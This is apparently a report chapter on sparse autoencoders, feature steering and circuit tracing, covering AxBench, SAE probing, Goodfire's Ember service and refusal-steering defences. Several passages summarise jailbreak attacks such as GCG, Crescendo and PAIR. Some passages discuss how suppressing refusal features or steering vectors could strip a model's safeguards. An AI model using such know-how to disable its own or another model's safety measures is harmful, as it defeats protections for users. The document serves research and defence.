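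Training a single dictionary took far less compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, eight billion tokens take about a day. A well-equipped university group could have done this for one layer, but researchers usually don't know in advance which layer, dictionary size or sparsity suits their task, and tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries for many layers. Few groups outside large companies had the chips, storage and engineers to produce that many dictionaries.

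Outsiders also had an alternative to Google's SAEs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented 256 SAEs from Fudan University in China, covering every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model. These dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 features and use a modified TopK rule. The team also published its software for training and viewing them, and hoped the release would save others from training the same SAEs again. Llama Scope has about an eighth as many dictionaries as Gemma Scope and covers only one model, but it shows that a university could build a complete suite. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*.

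### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) made the most direct comparison between SAEs and other ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, it used 500 Neuronpedia labels of Gemma Scope features as concepts to find in text or introduce into the model's answers.

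The competing methods learned each concept from 144 short examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to express the concept, and the Gemma model supplied ordinary responses for the other half. Wu and colleagues put the cost of the examples for one concept at less than a cent. The detection test also included deliberately confusing texts, which used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

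To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model follow general instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model judged the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and were fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but never addresses the question therefore scores zero.

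The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method in AxBench | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
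| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector (difference between average activations) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. Both steered far better than SAE features. The simple steering vector also did better than an SAE, though all the methods that add a fixed direction were weak. The gap between prompting and SAEs was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both.

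The two SAE rows show that a poor choice of feature explains the detection result but not the steering result. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best recognised each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the level of a classifier that only counts words, but steering became slightly worse.

The test favoured SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from the dictionary's own list of features. But if a feature's label was wrong, the feature was tested on producing a concept it did not represent. Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the poor performance to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

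### Probing

Even if SAE features are poor for steering, they might make better probes, especially when examples are scarce or unreliable. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the emotion in a tweet. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope.

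For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding these SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results on new test data. For each task, they used whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly, which can happen because the best method on validation data isn't always the best on test data.

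SAE probes helped little under harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in either case. SAE probes also showed no advantage over an ordinary probe when up to half the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, they often did worse. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French, a limit the label did not indicate.

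Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes were the best choice rose from 2.2%, using only the last token, to 19.6%. This seemed to support Anthropic, but the comparison was unfair because the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. Once the team gave them a good way to combine information from all tokens, the SAE figure fell to 8.7%. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that throughout the project, promising SAE results kept disappearing when they built a stronger alternative, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

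SAEs did help the team find problems in datasets. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a test of grammar. Three language models voting on 1,000 sentences judged about a quarter of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. Another feature was good at telling AI-written text from human text, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The team found the same problems with ordinary probes after looking at the examples those probes scored highest. The advantage of SAEs was convenience, because Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for every feature.

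Kantamneni and colleagues did not claim that SAEs are useless. Probing is only one task, and they thought even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance.

### Google DeepMind changes course

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had said in an earlier update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. By April 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team, including several of Gemma Scope's creators, had announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. They based this decision partly on a test closely related to safety, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B.

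The training data combined harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks attached. The team disguised some of the harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-looking request contained. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new disguises. On this test, an ordinary linear probe trained on 4,046 examples had an AUROC of 0.999. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted that data well but was clearly worse than the linear probe on the final test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

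Some of the loss came from the SAEs' reconstruction, which discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the final test than one trained on the originals. This cannot explain the whole loss, and Smith and colleagues were unsure what caused the rest. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to describe it. Alternatively, the model may have such a concept and the SAE may have missed it. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones, so training a probe on only a few features would not favor the useful ones.

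SAEs had also helped the linear probes in this experiment. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, because the probes might have learned to rely on them. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets, but they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

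The result was more encouraging for the safety of deployed models than for SAEs. Smith and colleagues had not expected linear probes to do so well, and concluded that developers could already use them to monitor frontier models with little compute.

### Choosing better features

Researchers who disagreed with the verdict on steering argued that the tests had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished between features that recognise a concept and features that make a model write about it. For each feature, they took the tokens that its direction would make most likely if passed straight to the model's output stage. An "input score" measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and an "output score" measures how well they match the change in the model's writing caused by steering with it.

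Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This would explain why, in AxBench, choosing the features that best detected a concept did not improve steering. The study tested only steering with one feature at a time, in the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* with a different way of labelling features. Posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange carry tags chosen by their authors, such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen treated each feature as a detector for each tag and looked for features that were active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs. With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close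 to the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues had reported, and equalled it for some Stack Exchange forums. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for most of the gain.

The improvement is real but easy to overstate. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model and prompting had scored 1.07. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and it remained ahead. The task had also changed. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested whether each method could produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features that already matched some tag well. A user who wants a particular concept may not find it among the best 50. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to a model, more useful in research than in a product.

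Steering with several features instead of one may help, because larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones (feature splitting), and a single feature may then cover only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour, which are commonly chosen for steering, were consistently not the best choice. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour worked about as well, which suggests adding them. Training the probe requires enough labelled data, which could also be used to compute a steering vector without an SAE.

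Users might also be able to avoid features with bad side effects if they could predict those effects before steering. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper measured each feature's stability, meaning how consistently it pushed the output in the same direction across different texts, and its collateral spread, meaning how many features in a later layer also changed, relative to the size of the effect. Duan then tried to predict both from facts known beforehand, such as how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction and which tokens it directly promotes.

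These facts predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or usual strength did, but the best predictor varied by model. On new texts in Llama, features that Duan expected to steer cleanly had a collateral score of 0.209, compared with 0.281 for those he expected to be messy. In Gemma the difference was tiny (0.433 and 0.450), and the method did not find more stable features. Even the features predicted to be clean had low stability in both larger models, about 0.2 compared with 0.61 in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 1 means that a feature always pushes along the same line.

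Duan also steered only the last token, at a strength of 1, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered a larger Gemma model on every token, at strengths from 100 to 575. A screening method that works at low strengths might fail at high ones. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread was already weaker at a strength of 2.

Better selection also cannot help if the dictionary lacks the right feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The proportion could be quite different in a real language model, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

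### What the tests mean for dual use

Anyone with a copy of Gemma 2 can ask it to write about baseball, and a short prompt works better than steering with a published feature. The release therefore added little to users' ability to make ordinary changes in the model's behaviour, for good or bad purposes. Steering with the features also added little to developers' ability to improve the model, since fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour worked better in AxBench.

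For removing safeguards, the relevant comparison is between SAE features and fine-tuning or ordinary steering vectors, both of which beat SAE features in AxBench. Prompting is not a relevant alternative, because a model with safeguards is trained to refuse harmful requests. Jørgensen and Hansen judged the extra risk from their method insignificant next to that of standard fine-tuning, but they did not test this. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tried to make a model comply with harmful requests, and refusal may not respond to steering in the same way as a topic like baseball.

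The DeepMind test is the most relevant evidence for defence, because chatbot operators need to detect harmful requests. A linear probe did this almost perfectly with about 4,000 examples and without an SAE. SAEs had an advantage only when researchers did not know what to look for, as with the question marks in the training data. That advantage probably helps people who study models more than people who attack them. Someone who wants to suppress refusal already knows which behaviour to target and can collect examples of it, while an auditor may be looking for a problem that nobody has described. Developers can also use SAEs to clean their training data, so the benefit is not limited to safety work.

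Open release allowed researchers to find these weaknesses. Wu and colleagues needed Gemma Scope's files and Neuronpedia's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used two public suites, but they could not check Anthropic's more favourable probing result because it came from a single dataset they could not access. Outsiders also could not run such tests on the dictionaries for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet.

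The tests also influenced the laboratory that had paid for the suite. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were disheartening but would not alone have changed the team's direction. They also cited three other studies: AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and one in which suppressing SAE features was worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. Of the three, only AxBench had no co-author from the Gemma Scope team.

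## December 2024 to early 2026: feature steering sold as a service

While researchers were finding that prompts and simple probes usually beat SAE features, the startup Goodfire was selling access to those features. Eric Ho and his co-founders started the company in 2024, and it raised a $7 million seed round that August. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes an early demonstration, a chat page that joined an SAE to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. Goodfire wanted people to try feature steering because most interpretability research had reached them only as papers or feature browsers.

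On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, which ran two newer Meta chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their SAEs on the company's servers. Customers did not need the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model or the skill to train SAEs. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability and named the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among its users. It said early partners were using it to raise models' scores on safety benchmarks, extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, and investigate how models handle personal information. The launch post includes no measurements for any of these uses.

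In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, though he was speaking as an investor. Goodfire sold one platform for both safety and capability work, promising customers better control and better performance. Its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* extended the method beyond language models by introducing Paint With Ember, a tool for creating and editing images by changing features inside an image model.

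### What customers could do with Ember

A customer first created a "variant", which consisted of a base model's name and a list of feature edits. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to choose the features. Feature search took a word or phrase and returned features with related meanings. Contrastive search compared two sets of example texts and looked for features that distinguished them. Auto Steer took a short description of the desired behaviour and chose the features and their strengths.

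Goodfire built Auto Steer because it was hard to find the right features and strengths in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. With Auto Steer, customers didn't have to pick features by their labels, but they still had to check the results. AxBench found ordinary prompts far more effective than steering, though it tested smaller models and did not include Ember.

Customers could also set Ember to edit features or stop an answer midway based on the model's activations, which they couldn't do with an ordinary prompt. In Goodfire's example, Ember sets two joke features to 0.5 whenever the model talks like a pirate, and stops the answer if the pirate features rise above 0.75. Customers who didn't know which features to use as the trigger could describe the condition in words and use Ember to find matching features.

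Other functions inspected the model without changing it. A customer could list the most active features in a conversation or at a single token, and could export feature strengths for use in other software. Ember also accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so a company that already used OpenAI's API could switch with few changes. A customer could save a variant as a small file, but the file contained only instructions for the edits, which Goodfire's servers had to carry out.

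Goodfire showed how to build a classifier from exported features. In its example, a decision tree predicted the sentiment of financial text using three features from Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the feature strengths, was right 75% of the time. Goodfire said such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than fine-tuning or prompting with examples, and might generalise better than fine-tuned ones.

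The launch post gives no accuracy for those alternatives, or for an ordinary probe, on the same texts. It also omits how common each sentiment was. If 60% of the texts had been neutral, a classifier that always output "neutral" would have scored 60%. The readable features do let customers check what the classifier's outputs are based on. Business expansion is an obvious sign of good news, but partial ownership stakes might only reflect a quirk of the dataset, which a customer who saw that label could investigate.

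### The Llama dictionaries

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire published the SAEs behind Ember, which anyone can download after accepting Meta's licence for the corresponding Llama model. The SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model covers layer 50 and has about 121 active features per token, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. The SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model covers layer 19 and has about 91, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*. Because they cover only one layer of each model, they are less suitable than Gemma Scope for research on how a computation develops from layer to layer, but Gemma Scope had no SAE for a 70-billion-parameter chat model.

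Goodfire trained the dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It reported that dictionaries with fewer features, and fewer active at once, worked better for steering but probably worse for classification. The company also removed about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. These figures include both dead and harmful features, so they don't show how many harmful features Goodfire found. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company also filtered what users sent to the hosted service and what the models returned.

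### Raising refusal on every prompt

Goodfire's most ambitious safety claim was that Ember could defend a model against jailbreaks. When Ember detected a pattern typical of a jailbreak, it could turn up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tested this on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and said the defence made the model much more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost". The claim rests on Goodfire's own test, but two independent studies of similar defences give a better idea of when it could be true.

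A month before Ember's launch, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) examined the simpler case in which the refusal feature stays high all the time. The team, from Microsoft and the nonprofit EleutherAI, used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model with extensive safety training. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on one of the model's layers, which took about a week on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

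To find a refusal feature, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests that includes jailbreaks. Feature 22373 raised refusals of harmful requests far more than most of the others.

The table shows its effects at two strengths. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

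| Phi-3 Mini in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher strength, the model refused nearly every harmful prompt, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. Its mathematics score fell by more than half. The reported safety gain may be slightly overstated, because the 250 prompts used to choose the feature came from the same test set.

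The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it answered badly, not because it refused. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. The SAE's reconstruction errors did not explain the drop either, since running the model on rebuilt activations without steering lowered its MMLU score by only about two points and slightly improved its GSM8K score. Turning up a philosophy feature could do even more damage than turning up refusal, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The problem therefore seems to come from strongly amplifying a single feature, whatever it represents.

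O'Brien and colleagues also tried Crescendo, an attack in which another language model leads a conversation from innocent questions to a harmful request in up to ten turns. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, while a safety instruction reduced it to 29.4%. These averages are unreliable, since Crescendo succeeded 71.2% of the time in another set of runs with a safety instruction, even though the single-turn results were identical. The researchers took the discrepancy as a sign that it is difficult to use a language model as the judge.

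Weaker steering offered a much better trade-off against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of text to a request to make the model start its answer with "Sure". Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0% and lowered the MMLU score by three points, with no loss on GSM8K. But the team had optimised the strings against models without steering, and an attacker with access to the steered model might find strings that work on it. In another attack, PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. Clamping one feature to 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%.

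O'Brien and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the two models that Ember offered. With one feature clamped to 1.5, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 59.8% to 72.8%, while the MMLU score fell by about two points and the GSM8K score did not fall. At 2.5, refusals reached 80.0%, but GSM8K fell from 78.9% to 60.7%. At 4, the model solved almost no mathematics problems. These clamp values would not carry over to Ember, because the team trained its own SAE on a different layer. The experiment does show that constant steering can raise refusals modestly with little loss of performance, but that larger increases substantially reduce performance.

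### Raising refusal only when a detector fires

Ember's defence was conditional, so a poor result for constant steering does not refute Goodfire's claim. The cost to ordinary users depends on how often the detector makes a mistake:

average accuracy = a − p(a − b)

Steering at the higher strength lowers Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on mathematics problems from 82.5% to 35.6%. If the model were steered only when a detector fired, a detector that fired on 5% of harmless prompts would lower average accuracy by about 2.3 points, and one that fired on 1% would lower it by about half a point. This assumes that the detector's mistakes fall evenly across easy and hard questions.

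In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference a detector makes. They used language models to write 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, each paired with a similar harmless request. For example, a request for ways to pass gray-market cash through an independent film's crowdfunding campaign as many small donations is paired with one for legitimate ways to promote such a campaign. The language models also revised requests that failed to draw harmful answers, until Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to about 90% of the harmful requests. The team kept a third of the requests for the final test.

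REINS first lets the model begin its normal answer, which the user never sees, and uses at most the first 32 tokens to estimate which SAE features are driving the model towards a harmful response. The model then generates a new answer with twelve of those features set to zero throughout. For the first eight tokens, REINS also strengthens two features that were active in prepared examples of refusals. An optional gate determines beforehand whether to do any of this, by averaging the SAE features over the user's prompt and comparing the result with a pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

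| Qwen3.5-4B-Base in the tests by Ding and colleagues | No steering | REINS on every prompt | REINS with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals of those requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Refusals of the matching harmless requests | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
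| MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

The gate turned on steering for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the others, which kept nearly all the safety gain while avoiding nearly all the damage to performance. Steering on every prompt lowered the MMLU-Pro score by less than five points but more than halved the conversation score, so a company that tested its defence only on multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the harm.

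These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Ding and colleagues calibrated the gate on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. People who invent new disguises, or who know about the gate, might evade it more often. The main models were also base models, which rarely refused to begin with. On Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, REINS reduced harmful answers only from 82.0% to 51.7%, even when it steered on every prompt.

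The study also includes a baseline, Refusal-SAE, credited to O'Brien and colleagues, which still gave harmful answers 65.0% of the time. The baseline suppresses features associated with harmful prompts and does not raise a refusal feature, so this result is weak evidence about their method or Ember's. Ding and colleagues also tested the refusal-strengthening half of REINS alone, which is closer to Ember's defence. It produced more refusals but left many harmful answers.

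With such an accurate gate, a fixed refusal may be a better response to a flagged prompt than steering. In the test on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, fixed refusals would have left harmful answers to at most 0.7% of the disguised requests, compared with 26.7% for REINS with the gate. They would have refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests, compared with 4.7% for REINS with the gate. Ding and colleagues did not include this option among their baselines, though Ember's rule for stopping an answer could have served much the same purpose. Steering makes more sense for borderline prompts, which an operator doesn't want to refuse outright, and O'Brien and colleagues had suggested using it there.

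Goodfire's claim about performance is therefore plausible if Ember's detector rarely fired on ordinary requests. Whether its claim about latency and cost holds depends more on the design. A service that already runs an SAE beside the model can check a few more features with little extra computation. REINS has to generate part of an answer and trace what caused it before it can respond to a flagged prompt, which takes extra time and computation.

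### The end of the public API

Goodfire deprecated Ember's API and its SAE demonstration in February 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. At an AI Engineer conference in 2025, a Goodfire employee presenting Ember found the features behind a Llama model's failure to keep information confidential and steered the model to correct it. AI Engineer notes that the demonstration fixed one failure, which is much less than the dependable control developers expect from ordinary software.

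The reason for the withdrawal is uncertain. According to API Evangelist, a website that tracks APIs, Goodfire is consolidating its interpretability work into a newer platform called Silico. This suggests the withdrawal was a change of product more than a response to misuse.

Customers lost the service that ran their saved variants, but the Llama dictionaries remained available as files. Neuronpedia had added hosted support for Llama 3.3 70B in late 2025, using Goodfire's SAE. Anyone with suitable hardware could still steer either model locally, where Goodfire's filters on prompts and answers had never applied.

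## 2025 and 2026: circuit tracing and Neuronpedia as shared infrastructure

When Goodfire withdrew Ember in February 2026, people could already search, inspect and steer the features of many open-weight models for free on Neuronpedia, a website whose code is public. They could also draw attribution graphs there with the circuit-tracer package.

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025. The company's researchers had earlier published graphs for its closed models, but outsiders who wanted graphs for an open model had to write their own software. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the package through the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the small non-profit that supports Neuronpedia, built the web version.

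### From a prompt to a graph

The user supplies the name of a model, a set of transcoders for it, and a prompt. The software runs the prompt and finds which transcoder features are active at each layer and token. The transcoders stand in for the model's MLPs, but their output is never exactly right, so the software also records the error at each layer and token:

e = MLP(x) − TC(x)

With these errors included, the replacement reproduces what the model computed on that prompt.

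Next, the software calculates how much each feature contributed to each later one. This is normally difficult, because attention and normalisation (a step that rescales activations) depend on the activations in complicated ways. As *circuit-tracer* explains, the solution is to freeze both at the values they had on the prompt. Each feature's reading, before the sparsity rule applies, is then a simple sum:

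rₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + bₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of an earlier feature s, wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of s on the reading of feature t, and bₜ is a constant. The prompt's tokens and the errors enter the sum in the same way as features. For example, if a feature for Texas has a reading of 5 and a constant of zero, 3 might come from the token "Dallas", 1.5 from a feature for American cities, and 0.5 from an error.

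One backward pass, the operation used in training to trace a loss back through a network, computes all the influences on one feature. An older method switched features off one at a time and had to run the model again for each. Faster alternatives to that method only estimated the influences, whereas the backward pass computes them exactly as long as attention and normalisation stay frozen.

The full graph is too dense to read, so the software prunes the features and connections with the least influence. The user chooses how much of the total influence to keep, for example 80% for features and 95% for connections. The user then reads example texts for each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups similar features by hand.

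At this point the graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because it describes a single frozen run. To test it, the user sets some features to new values while the original model runs and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### The Dallas prompt

Hanna, Piotrowski and their mentors at Anthropic demonstrated circuit tracing on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach Austin by first identifying Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Their graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features, showed a group of Texas features between the two cities. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a group of California features in the same role.

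They then changed the features on the Dallas prompt. They multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, and "Sacramento" was not among its five most likely answers. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was first with 30.3%, and "Austin" had fallen to 8.7%. (The chart with these figures words the prompt slightly differently.)

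This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step, but weaker evidence about how much that step normally matters, because the team changed the features' activations much more than an ordinary prompt would.

Neuronpedia added a similar test to its website that summer. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) described two results for the same prompt. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing those for Texas made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. The second result is especially useful because the model still named a state capital, so the two groups of features seem to have different functions. Lin called this fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis, but not proof.

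The intervention step can also steer longer text. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma 2 2B normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the features for Spanish to −2 times their usual strength at every token, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

### What a graph leaves out

Because the software freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team has worked on this problem, and Neuronpedia announced support for circuit tracing with attention in April 2026. Graphs also contain error nodes, which have no readable content. If much of the influence in a graph comes from them, the graph may miss the important mechanism.

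Each graph also explains only one next token on one prompt. *circuit-tracer* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of how a model does a whole task, and that labelling and grouping features still takes a lot of manual work.

Long prompts make this worse because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so doubling the prompt makes the table of influences about four times as large. In August 2025, Neuronpedia limited graphs for Qwen3 4B to 64 tokens, while an AI agent's record of its work can run to many thousands.

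These limits may be why safety research with the method had not gone very far. When the paper appeared in November 2025, there were case studies of refusals, jailbreaks and misleading explanations by models, but no one had used circuits to study any of them systematically.

The circuit-tracer package made the method much cheaper to try. It saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them. Gemma 2 2B fits on a GPU with 15 GB of memory, which Google offers free through Colab, while larger models need up to 40 GB. The package also handles models with 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work of this kind had covered at most 2 billion.

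Someone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards could use the same package to look for refusal features and suppress them, but they would need a suitable set of transcoders and would have to generate and interpret graphs. Computing a steering vector from two sets of prompts takes far less work.

### Gemma Scope 2

Circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model but does not train them. The first graphs on Neuronpedia used the transcoders Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Piotrowski trained others for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

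On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection covering ten Gemma 3 models, with a base version and a chat version at each of five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). It includes SAEs and a transcoder for every layer of every model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

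Only the two smallest sizes have cross-layer transcoders, the type that gives the simplest graphs, because these transcoders need far more parameters in larger models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and every later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders, whereas ordinary transcoders need one per layer. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers, so it needs 351 decoders. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and would need 1,953, each larger because the model's activation vectors are longer.

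McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, described how they kept the cost down even for small models. They started the cross-layer transcoders from features that they had already trained for single layers, and left out features that nearly duplicated one from an earlier layer. They also improved the transcoders by adding a direct path from input to output:

ŷ = Df + c + Wx

The matrix W handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features don't have to. This made reconstruction more accurate. It also made graphs simpler, since fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence.

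Researchers who want to trace a computation in the 27-billion-parameter model must therefore use ordinary transcoders, which produce more complicated graphs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also warns that graphs for large models can take a lot of computation, and suggests building them with dictionaries of about 16,000 features instead of 262,000.

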